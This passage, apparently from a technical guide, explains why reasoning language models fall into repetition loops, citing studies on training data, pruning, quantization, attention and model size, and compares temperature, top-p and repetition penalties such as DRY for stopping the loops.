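A model can also loop when no single step is especially hard. On the divisibility problem, the student moved forward but made the same mistake each time it started over.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by changing the training walks. At the hub, each walk now took one of the five exits at random and followed it to the end. If that wasn't the goal, the walk went back to the start and tried again. A perfect learner would give each exit a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, with errors of around 0.05, but the errors were similar on each visit. The exit with a slightly higher probability than the others tended to keep it, so greedy decoding kept taking that exit. On average, the network visited its most-used exit 11.84 times per puzzle, and it reached the goal in 44.43% of puzzles.

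Copying its own earlier choice can't fully explain why the network takes the same exit again. The second-ranked exit was also the same on consecutive visits 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never takes it, so there was no earlier choice to copy.

Sampling at any positive temperature tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Temperature works much better here than in the first puzzle because the errors are small.

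Changing the training data worked too. Pipis and colleagues made the training walks favour untried exits by subtracting 0.1 from the probability of each exit already visited and sharing the difference among the others. A network trained on these walks never took the same exit twice under greedy decoding, and it solved every puzzle. But the puzzle has five clearly separate options, and in real reasoning it is much harder to tell whether a new attempt differs from earlier ones.

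The two mechanisms can also combine. In a version with ten exits, the training walks took the correct exit half the time and split the other half among four wrong ones, giving each of those a probability of 0.125. Suppose the network can't tell the exits apart until it has tried one. After trying a wrong exit, it can recognize that exit and give it the same 0.125 probability it had in the training walks. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the exit that just failed is the most probable choice. The trained network looped heavily, visiting its most-used exit almost 17 times per puzzle. Pipis and colleagues offer this arithmetic as a possible explanation, but they haven't shown that the network works this way.

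An evaluator could look for persistent errors in a real model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to its options each time it returns to the same decision. If the ranking of the options barely changes after a failed attempt, the model isn't making use of the failure. With an agent, the evaluator would also need to check that the history still includes the failed attempt, because a harness that shortens the history may have deleted it.

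### Impasses, long arithmetic and questions without an answer

Duan and colleagues looked at what came just before the looping text. They compared 50 outputs that looped with 50 that didn't, concentrating on words that often open a sentence when the model is about to change direction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Before a statement loop, these words clustered together and received a larger share of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. Both measures peaked just before the exact repetition began.

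Their explanation is that the model reaches an impasse, where it can't find a solution but doesn't stop reasoning. Each time it tries again, it adds more of these words, which draw its attention away from the rest of the problem.

The first half of this is convincing, but the second half has weaker evidence. A stuck model might write "Wait" more often and also loop, without the word causing the loop. These words are also common in reasoning that simply goes wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which "alternatively" was more than four times as common in incorrect outputs from the Nemotron models as in correct ones. To show that the words cause looping, an experimenter would have to suppress them and check whether the model loops less on the same problems.

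Numerical loops seem to start differently. Long divisions and square roots often produce runs of repeated digits, and once these digits fill the recent text, the model tends to continue the pattern. Models without reasoning training also loop this way, so the looping doesn't depend on learning to backtrack.

Some of these loops may be correct answers. In one sample task that Duan and colleagues print, the model must give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros. The answer is longer than the 500 digits that LoopBench's loop rule allows for, so a model that writes one digit per token would trigger the rule by answering correctly. The sample doesn't show how many tasks are like this, but it is a reason to treat the numerical loop rates with some caution. A cleaner test would compare calculations of the same length, some with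 repeating digits and some without.

A model can also reach an impasse because the question has no answer. Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to N are divisible by 3 or 5, expecting a single number, but forgets to say what N is. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions with a missing fact like this. Their responses were two to four times as long as on well-defined questions, and the models often returned to the question repeatedly and guessed at what the user meant. Many noticed early that something was missing but kept reasoning anyway. Models without reasoning training gave shorter answers and quickly identified the missing fact.

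Those figures measure length, so they don't give a loop rate, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But the pattern described is a semantic loop, and an operator can easily check whether a missing fact is the cause. If supplying the fact stops the loop in several runs with the same settings, the incomplete question was probably the trigger.

### Damage from compressing a model

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes some of its weights, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. Either can introduce loops that the original model didn't have.

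In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models by setting between 50% and 70% of their weights to zero. They tested pruned versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems that the unpruned model had solved. Increasing pruning from 50% to 60% raised the share of outputs that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

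At 60% pruning, 41.4% of the unfinished outputs already contained the answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. On the 2025 AIME, raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 cut the share of unfinished outputs at 50% pruning from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy hardly changed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models could still recognise a good place to stop. They gave the pruned models correct reasoning from the full model and measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning token at the point where the full model had stopped. On the AIME problems, this probability was 0.957 for the 7B model pruned by 60%, and 0.036 at 70% pruning. So a moderately pruned model can recognise an ending but often fails to reach one in its own reasoning, while a heavily pruned model has mostly lost the ability to recognise one.

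The same study measured starting a loop and continuing one separately. Nguyen and colleagues took reasoning in which the full model had already reached the answer and had the pruned models continue it. They labelled a paragraph a repeat if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of any earlier paragraph. The table gives the results for the 7B model on the AIME problems.

| Weights removed | Chance of a repeat after a new paragraph | Chance of a repeat after a repeated paragraph |
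|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 28.3% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 32.7% |
| 70% | 8.5% | 30.7% |

The first column measures how often repetition starts, and the second how often it continues. Removing half the weights made repetition almost ten times as likely to continue, but less than twice as likely to start. Further pruning mainly affected how often it started. In the 14B model both numbers kept rising, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

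Even in the pruned 7B model, about two-thirds of repeated paragraphs were followed by a new one, so the model often returned to old material and then moved on. But the measure could miss some of the worst loops, because a line that repeats without a paragraph break counts as part of a single paragraph.

The effect of quantization is harder to judge because compressed models have often been both pruned and quantized. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, separated the two effects. The model, Ornith-1.5-122B, has 256 subnetworks called experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. Jha kept 64 experts per layer and quantized the weights to about two bits each. On 120 programming problems, the pruned model looped until it reached the token limit 44 times, while the unpruned model at the same precision never did. The remaining experts were identical in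 both models, so the loops came from removing the others.

That result doesn't rule out quantization as a cause of loops in other models. Jha cites work by Alimaskina and colleagues, who found that two-bit quantization caused loops in reasoning models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which aren't mixture-of-experts models. The effect may depend on the model's size, its design or the method of quantization. An operator who suspects compression can check by running the original and compressed models on the same prompts with the same settings. If the model was both pruned and quantized, testing a version with only one of those changes shows which one causes the loops.

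### What keeps a loop going

Once a model has repeated itself a few times, another repeat usually becomes more likely. Pipis and colleagues tracked the probability of the top-ranked token in both of the student's contest attempts. That probability varied normally at first, then climbed towards 1 after the final loop began.

Adding a few looping walks to the training data, one in a thousand, produced the same effect in the star puzzle. The probability of jumping back to the start then rose towards 1 as the loop continued, whereas without these walks it stayed near 0.3 however often the network had already jumped back. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34 per puzzle. The network had learned that a walk which has looped several times will probably keep looping. A language model could learn the same thing from a few highly repetitive documents.

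But this requires an existing loop. When Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the version of the puzzle that favours untried exits, nothing changed, because the network never took the same exit twice. Adding them also had little effect when sampling broke up the repetition early. In the version where the network chooses among equally good exits, they needed one looping walk in a hundred to clearly raise the network's confidence, and this increased looping only slightly at a temperature of 0.2.

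Duan and colleagues compared a model's activations for the same token in successive rounds of a loop, such as the "But" that opens each repeated paragraph. After several rounds, the activations were almost identical, which they call state collapse. This is a clear internal sign of a loop and is useful for early warning. It doesn't explain much by itself, because nearly identical recent text should produce nearly identical activations, whatever started the repetition.

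A more specific explanation involves attention. Duan and colleagues found that their models attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. This works well for ordinary text, but in a loop the recent text consists of repeats, so the model bases its next token mainly on them.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, add a reason why the pattern can be so stable. Many models use a method of encoding position in which the attention between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them, and on nothing else about where they are. Suppose the text repeats every P tokens. The token at position t then closely matches the one at t − P, and an earlier token at position i matches the one at i − P. The distance within each pair is also the same, so:

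attention score(t, i) ≈ attention score(t − P, i − P)

The model therefore weights its recent text almost exactly as it did one round earlier, and tends to produce the same next token.

Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention on Qwen3-1.7B, which looped every time on prompts designed to cause loops. When the software detected a loop and removed the repeated text, along with some older context, from what the model could attend to, the loop rate fell to 1.3%. Removing text throughout the run, whether or not there were signs of a loop, only lowered the rate to 79.8%. This supports the idea that the repeated text sustains the loop, at least in very small models with greedy decoding.

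Xu and colleagues also blame the cache, which stores the model's earlier computations for reuse. A cache that discards some tokens to save memory could contribute to looping, but a full cache can't, because it stores the same values the model would get by computing them again. One common method of discarding tokens keeps those that have received the most attention, which in a loop are often the repeated ones. On one set of prompts, this method raised Qwen3-1.7B's loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8%. The starting rate was so high that the size of the effect is hard to judge, but an operator who uses such a method should also test the model with a full cache.

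Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that produce the repetition. Duan and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies two candidates. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current text and continue it the same way, while "repetition neurons" become active during repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues found that editing a single neuron can remove some loops.

These edits may not work on new problems. Jha had Claude Opus 5.5 design an edit to the four attention heads it had singled out in the pruned model's loops. On the 120 problems used to develop the edit, the model solved 81, up from 71. On 124 new problems, it solved 68, compared with 74 without the edit. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. A part of the network can be very active during a loop without causing it, so the only good test is to change that part and try the model on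 problems that weren't used to choose it.

### Whether larger models loop less

If small models loop because they can't learn the hard steps, larger ones should loop less. The AIME study's results fit this prediction. But Duan and colleagues found no clear link between model size and looping on LoopBench, and they concluded that looping comes from how models generate text, not from limited capacity.

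The two studies used different tasks, settings and models. Duan and colleagues' results for three temperatures make it possible to check which of these differences matter. The table shows the percentage of LoopBench tasks on which each model looped.

| Model | Numerical loops, T = 0.1 / 0.6 / 1 | Statement loops, T = 0.1 / 0.6 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 61.4 / 44.9 / 3.9 |
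| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.4 / 19.1 / 12.9 | 45.1 / 37.1 / 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 / 14.0 / 11.4 | 45.4 / 36.0 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3 / 18.9 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 10.4 / 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6 / 22.0 / 13.4 | 7.1 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4 / 26.4 / 18.0 | 7.6 / 4.3 / 0.9 |

The effect of model size depends on the type of loop. In both families, the largest model has fewer statement loops than the smallest at every temperature, but in Qwen3, numerical loops increase with size at every temperature. Adding the two types together hides both trends. The AIME problems that Pipis and colleagues used don't require hundreds of decimal places, and these six models produced at most one numerical loop each on the 30 AIME problems in any of the three settings. The AIME study therefore mostly measured statement loops, which do become rarer with size.

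The studies also covered different ranges of model sizes. In the AIME study, the biggest drop in looping came between DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models, but Duan and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 7B. The results nearly agree from 7B to 32B for DeepSeek, the only family both groups tested at these sizes. Looping fell by about a quarter in the AIME study and by 19% to 27% on LoopBench, depending on the temperature.

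Temperature greatly changes the rates but doesn't reverse the trend in statement loops. The repetition penalty is harder to rule out because Duan and colleagues used the same value in every run of the open models.

Model families differ so much in how often they loop that a comparison across all the models would probably miss a moderate effect of size within each family. At a temperature of 0.6, four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had total loop rates ranging from 15% to 62%. The model with the lowest rate, a later DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, looped far less than DeepSeek's older 32B model.

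Two other studies support the within-family result. Wolf and colleagues found fewer loops among the failed attempts of larger DeepSeek models, and Xu and colleagues found that larger models went longer before repeating themselves on loop-inducing prompts. Still, models in the same family can differ in more than size, and some of the gaps are small. In 700 tasks at a temperature of 1, the smallest Qwen3 model produced 15 statement loops and the largest produced 6. The star-puzzle networks allow the cleanest comparison because they differed only in size, but they are far simpler than a language model.

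Limited capacity probably causes some statement loops, and the results from Duan and colleagues don't rule this out. Their explanation fits numerical loops better, since these were more common in the larger Qwen3 models. Pipis and colleagues also suspect that a model of any size will loop if the problem is hard enough, but they haven't tested this.

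## Choosing sampling settings and repetition penalties

Sampling settings are usually the first thing to try against looping, because an operator can change them without retraining the model. Adjusting temperature helps most before a loop is established. After that, whether the model escapes the loop depends more on which tokens the sampler discards and how strongly it penalizes repetition.

### Temperature

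Suppose each round of a loop contains one real decision, where the model assigns probability 0.8 to the token that continues the loop and 0.2 to a single alternative. At temperature 1, the chance of ten more rounds is 0.8 to the 10th power, or about 11%. At temperature 0.6, the token's probability rises to 0.91 and the chance of ten more rounds rises to 39%. At temperature 0.2, the figures are 0.999 and 99%.

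Repetition tends to push the probability of the token that continues the loop towards 1, and ordinary temperatures then make little difference. If that probability is 0.9999, sampling at temperature 1 leaves the loop only once in 10,000 such steps. Liquid AI gives this as the reason it still found significant looping at a temperature of 0.67.

Most developers of open reasoning models recommend a fairly high temperature. Pipis and colleagues cite the model pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual minimum for such models at 0.5 to 0.7. Qwen3's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, which limits sampling to the 20 most probable tokens. The recommendation for Llama 3.1 is 0.6 with top-p 0.9. These settings don't prevent all loops. When Chen and Wang used them to generate structured text, such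 as tables, lists and JSON, they found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

Users of some newer hosted models can't change these settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k, and a request that sets a frequency or presence penalty returns an error. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, lists the same three settings as ignored by Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5. If requests loop on one of these models, the customer has to change the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the token limit or the model. The rest of this section is therefore mainly for people who run open models.

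A high temperature breaks up loops but doesn't correct the learning errors behind them, so walks in the harder star-graph task still averaged 67.4 steps at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. At temperatures where looping had mostly disappeared, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer answers than their teacher, QwQ-32B.

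Randomness can also lower accuracy, because the model outputs less likely tokens more often. After Liquid AI trained most of the loops out of two small models, both scored best near temperature 0. High temperatures may therefore be recommended more because they reduce looping than because they improve reasoning, at least for models of this size. Operators of models that rarely loop should test lower temperatures too.

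### Why a loop lasts

Chen and Wang start from a loop that has already begun and ask what it would take to leave it. While the model stays in the loop, every future token is known in advance, and so is the text that the model will have before it at each step. Its probability for each of those tokens is therefore a fixed number, which a researcher can compute without sampling anything. Multiplying the numbers for all the tokens in one copy of the repeated text gives Q, the chance of completing that copy. The chance of completing m more copies is a product:

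Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9995, the probability of repeating the whole sentence, Q, is about 0.99. If Q stayed the same, the chance of 100 more copies would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. A limit of 30,000 tokens leaves room for 1,500 copies, so this loop would almost certainly end before the limit.

In practice, Q usually rises as the copies accumulate. Chen and Wang repeated Wikipedia sentences up to 200 times and measured the probabilities in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy was about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B but only about 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a loop has about a 79% chance of lasting another 1,500 copies, so it would usually continue until the limit.

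Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop at a given step. With a threshold of 0.9, a loop token with a probability of 0.9 or more reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler discards every other token. If the loop token has a probability of 0.89, the sampler has to keep at least one other token, and the loop can end there.

A loop becomes inescapable only if every position in it locks and stays locked, because one open position per copy is enough to escape. Under top-p 0.9, half of the test sentences had locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. Across the eleven models, between 71% and 100% of a sample of repeated texts were locked throughout the last ten copies measured, but none were when the sampler used the models' full probabilities.

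Other ways of discarding tokens have the same effect. Greedy decoding locks a position whenever the loop token ranks first. Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it locks a position when the loop token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable token.

The order in which temperature and top-p are applied also matters. The widely used Transformers library applies temperature first by default. A temperature of 0.7 then raises a probability of 0.823 to 0.9, so with top-p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.823 is already the only one left to choose from, and the position is locked. Lowering the temperature therefore makes it easier to get trapped in a loop. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, applies top-p first by default. Temperature then doesn't affect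 which positions lock, and raising it can't free a locked one.

Turning off top-p removes the locks, but most of the long loops remain. Chen and Wang ran 360 structured requests on each of two models at temperature 0.6, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' settings, 59 of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until the limit. With no tokens discarded, the counts were 53 and 40. Raising the temperature to 1, again with no tokens discarded, reduced them to 24 and 0, but the average share of requested items that Llama produced also fell, from 66.1% to 46.7%.

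### Penalties with an upper bound

Repetition penalties adjust the model's raw scores, which the software then converts into probabilities. Subtracting 1 from a token's score divides its odds by about 2.7, so we can calculate how a penalty affects a locked position.

A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. A token that has those odds after a penalty of 1 must have had odds of about 24.5 to 1 before it, which is a probability of 0.961. The same calculation gives the other rows.

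| Penalty on the loop token | Probability at which top-p 0.9 locks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.9945 |

A position may lock slightly below these values, because the penalty can also weaken competing tokens that have appeared before. A penalty with an upper bound only raises the threshold, and a strong enough loop will still pass it. After 200 copies, the typical token in Chen and Wang's repeated sentences had odds of about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. Reducing the Gemma odds to 9 to 1 would take a penalty of almost 16.

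A penalty that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed preference for the loop. More precisely, Chen and Wang prove that the loop must end if the penalty outgrows the loop token's lead over all the tokens not yet used in the text. Those tokens matter because they carry no penalty. The common penalties differ in whether they meet this condition:

- A **presence penalty** subtracts the same amount from every token that has appeared, however often.
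- A **frequency penalty** subtracts an amount for each earlier appearance.
- A **multiplicative penalty**, which most software simply calls the repetition penalty, divides positive scores by a set factor and multiplies negative ones by it.
- **DRY**, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and the amount grows with the length of the copy. Certain characters, known as sequence breakers, end a copy.

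The last column below gives the range across the eleven models for loops that stayed locked under top-p 0.9 with the penalty added.

| Penalty | As the loop continues | Test loops still locked |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, 1.0 | Stays the same | 19–100% |
| Frequency, counting the whole text | Grows steadily | 0% |
| Frequency, 0.5, counting the last 64 tokens | Stops growing | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, covering the last 64 tokens | Bounded if the scores are | 7–99% |
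| DRY, no breakers in the loop | Grows exponentially | 0% |
| DRY, breakers in the loop | Stops growing | 0–100%, depending on their spacing |

The frequency penalty appears twice because whether it can keep growing depends on its look-back window, the stretch of recent text in which it counts tokens. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per appearance and a loop is 16 tokens long, with no token repeated within it. After 200 copies, counting over the whole text gives each token a penalty of 100. A 64-token window holds only four copies, so the penalty stops growing at 2. If the loop is 80 tokens long, each token last appeared outside the 64-token window and gets no penalty. A short window can still work well on a loop of one word, which would appear 64 times in the window and get a penalty of 32.

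By default, llama.cpp applies repetition penalties over a window of the last 64 tokens. If a frequency penalty doesn't stop a loop, the operator should therefore check the window size before raising the penalty. Every window is finite in practice, so the penalty can stop a loop only if it grows large enough before the window fills up.

A frequency penalty applied to the whole text can guarantee that a model leaves a loop but still ruin the output. At 0.1 per appearance, a comma that has appeared 200 times carries a penalty of 20, which makes another comma almost impossible. Long reasoning easily reaches such counts. Ginart and colleagues found that the frequency penalty failed badly on QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, even at low values. In one example, with a penalty of 0.3 and temperature 0, QwQ-32B repeated one token until its penalty became too large, then switched to repeating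 another.

In Chen and Wang's structured tasks, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of outputs that looped until they hit the output limit from 59 to 6 on Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 7 on Llama-3.1-8B. But with the penalty, Llama produced only 43.3% of the requested items on average, down from 66.1%.

### The multiplicative penalty

In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) traces a different flaw in the multiplicative penalty to the zero point of the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so where the scores sit relative to zero doesn't affect a model's normal behaviour. But the penalty treats positive and negative scores differently, so its effect does depend on where zero falls.

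If a token that has already appeared has a score of 2 and a new token has a score of 1, a repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers the first score to about 1.54, which is still the higher of the two. Subtracting 10 from both original scores gives −8 and −9 and leaves the probabilities before the penalty unchanged. But the penalty then lowers the first score to −10.4, below the new token's −9.

Models differ widely in how many previously used tokens have positive scores. In Hollows's tests, the share was 17% in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Hollows also ran five models twice, adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. With a multiplicative penalty of 1.3 and greedy decoding, 58% to 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. With a presence penalty, the text was identical. A multiplicative setting that works on one model may therefore be much too strong or too weak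 on another.

The penalty is especially risky for structured output, where the same brackets, commas and quotation marks have to recur. If the correct token has a score of 20, a penalty of 1.1 lowers it by about 1.8, while a penalty of 1.3 lowers it by about 4.6. The larger reduction is enough to rank a closing bracket below the next option even if the bracket was originally about 100 times as probable.

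Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on generating JSON to match 200 real-world specifications. The model produced valid output 97% of the time without a repetition penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1 and 23% with a penalty of 1.3. In llama.cpp, 29% of outputs were valid at 1.3, and the default 64-token window reduced this to 12% because it concentrated the penalty on the most recent punctuation. Ollama, another program for running models locally, applies a penalty of 1.1 unless the user changes it.

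One possible repair is to apply the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities, which don't depend on the zero point. With this change, the rate of valid JSON at a penalty of 1.3 returned to 97%. However, the repaired penalty has little effect on strong loops, because a token with a probability near 1 has a logarithm near 0, and multiplying that by 1.3 hardly changes it. On six of seven models, Hollows could not make the repaired penalty suppress repetition as much as the ordinary one does at 1.3.

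A mild multiplicative penalty can still be worth trying. When Chen and Wang applied a penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens to Qwen3-4B, the number of outputs that looped to the limit fell from 59 to 22. Its share of valid JSON rose from 27% to 51%, though with only 45 outputs per setting. Liquid AI calls this kind of penalty "a band-aid solution", and Ginart and colleagues found that on reasoning benchmarks the best multiplicative setting still left loops in up to about 4% of low-temperature runs.

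### DRY and its blind spot

DRY avoids much of this damage because it ignores tokens that merely recur. It looks for the longest earlier passage that matches the end of the current text, then penalizes the token that came next in that passage. With llama.cpp's usual values, the penalty for a match of M tokens is:

0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2), for matches of two tokens or more

The penalty is 1.4 for a three-token match, 7.5 for a six-token match and about 70 for a ten-token match. In a verbatim loop, the match grows with every token, so the penalty soon becomes overwhelming.

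Some text has to repeat, such as speakers' names in a dialogue. DRY therefore has sequence breakers, which by default are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match can't extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) found that without breakers, DRY wrongly penalized formatting tokens more than 23 times as often.

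Weidmann, who proposed DRY, tested it with colleagues on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeat of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Equally frequent random changes to the scores had almost no effect, so the reduction depended on matching the text. In a blind comparison, people preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and that of a 1.15 multiplicative penalty in 8%. However, the repetition measure includes harmless reuse of short phrases, so it can't show how many runaway outputs DRY prevents.

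Chen and Wang counted runaway outputs directly and found that the sequence breakers leave a gap. Suppose a model writing JSON gets stuck on this line:

> "status": "ok",

The quotation marks and colon divide the line into very short pieces. However many times it repeats, the match never gets past the last breaker, so it may never reach the two tokens at which the penalty begins. The penalty depends on the longest stretch of the loop without a breaker. If that stretch is g tokens long, the longest possible match is g − 1, which gives these upper bounds:

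| Longest stretch without a breaker (g) | Largest DRY penalty |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer tokens | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 13.1 |

To test this, Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every g tokens of repeated sentences. Of the sentences that locked under top-p 0.9, 61% stayed locked with DRY at g = 6 and 0.2% at g = 8. When they inserted semicolons, which aren't breakers, DRY unlocked every sentence. The pattern also held when six models wrote freely with DRY on, as none of the 199 loops had a stretch of more than seven tokens without a breaker.

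Loops are most common in structured text. With the developers' settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and never in prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose. Removing all the sequence breakers from the DRY repetition penalty eliminated the loops that Chen and Wang could detect in both models, but it also roughly halved the share of valid JSON compared with ordinary DRY.

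### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang's solution is to count copies as well as measure their length. Their count term checks how often the last 24 tokens have appeared before, breakers included, and which token followed each time. If the same token followed c times, the penalty on it is:

0.8 × 3^(c − 2), for counts of two or more

The penalty is 0.8 at a count of two, 2.4 at three, 7.2 at four and 21.6 at five. It applies to breakers too, so it also covers lines of JSON. In the most extreme case Chen and Wang measured under top-p 0.9, a whole-text frequency penalty of 0.1 might need 376 copies to unlock a position. For loops at least 24 tokens long, the count term needs at most seven copies.

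They tested it on five models with up to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4-mini. Each wrote 360 structured outputs per setting, or 1,800 in total, with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

| Setting | Outputs with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampler | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

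DRY alone roughly halved the loops, and adding the count term removed most of the rest. The remaining 34 counted as loops because the text had repeated at least five times, but the model then stopped repeating itself. Such loops ended after a median of six repetitions on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the count term slowed Qwen3-4B by about 5% compared with DRY alone. The count term isn't a standard option, since Chen and Wang wrote it as a patch to llama.cpp.

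### What stopping the loops costs

A penalty on repeated passages can also interfere with correct work. Math solutions repeat expressions from line to line, and DRY starts to penalize this after only a few tokens. Chen and Wang measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, which has harder competition problems. The last three columns give the change in percentage points from the default sampler.

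| Model and test | Default accuracy | DRY | DRY and count term | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −10.8 | −1.0 |

The changes with the count term alone are small enough to be due to chance, so the loss comes from DRY's penalty on match length. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. On most of the MATH-500 problems that it solved without DRY but failed with it, the model ran until the token limit, so DRY caused some of the runaway reasoning it is meant to prevent.

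Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss. On Llama-3-70B, GSM8K accuracy was 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their DRY looked back only 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's tests, but that explains only part of the difference, because Qwen3-4B was still 9.2 points below its default accuracy on MATH-500 with the shorter window. Larger models may be less affected by the penalty, and GSM8K solutions are short. Neither result covers a large reasoning model on hard problems, so anyone using DRY on one should measure accuracy with and without it.

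Copying accuracy drops even more. When asked to repeat a text word for word several times, both models succeeded more than 90% of the time by default and about 10% of the time with DRY, with or without the count term. On a stricter set of 160 attempts, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times by default, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count term alone. When a task required the same long note in every record, the models added extra spaces to later copies, which kept them from matching the earlier text but made the records wrong.

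The better choice therefore depends on the task. For long lists, DRY and the count term work well together, because DRY also pushes the model towards new items. Four of the five models produced a smaller share of the requested items with the count term alone than with DRY, by 4.2 to 6.5 points. For reasoning or copying, the count term alone does much less harm.

Ginart and colleagues propose a gentler penalty on repeated passages, based on the way compression software finds repeats. Their method compares the last 32 tokens with the 512 before them, and penalizes a token more if it would extend a long, recent match. They tested it with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions, with a limit of about 24,000 tokens. Loops almost disappeared, even with greedy decoding, and accuracy didn't fall.

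By Chen and Wang's criterion, this penalty is bounded. At the recommended strength, it can change the gap between two tokens' logits by at most about 2.7. With the top-p setting of 0.95 that Ginart and colleagues used, the loop token can therefore still become the only one available to sample once its probability before the penalty passes about 0.9965. The penalty probably works by breaking up repetition before it reaches that point. Its low bound may also explain why it doesn't disrupt mathematical working, since DRY can subtract 70 from a token's logit for a ten-token match. Chen and Wang didn't test this penalty, and its performance on structured text is unknown.

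None of these penalties stops a semantic loop, and they may even encourage the model to reword what it repeats. On Qwen3-4B, adding the count term to DRY raised the share of outputs with mostly near-identical lines but no verbatim loop from 8.9% to 12.2%. The combined share of outputs with either kind of repetition still fell, from 21.1% to 14.4%.

### From symptom to setting

It's best to change one setting at a time and compare accuracy as well as loop rates.

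| Symptom | Setting to try | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loops mainly at temperature 0 or close to it | The developer's recommended temperature, often about 0.6 | Results vary between runs, and answers may be longer than necessary |
| Loops continue in llama.cpp however high the temperature is | Apply temperature before top-p, or turn off top-p | Unlikely tokens appear more often, which can lower quality |
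| A frequency penalty doesn't stop a loop of a sentence or more | A longer look-back window | Common words and punctuation become hard to use in long outputs |
| Verbatim loops in prose | DRY | Requested copying mostly fails, and accuracy in mathematics can fall |
| Verbatim loops in long reasoning | The compression-based penalty, if the software supports it | Intentional repetition may suffer |
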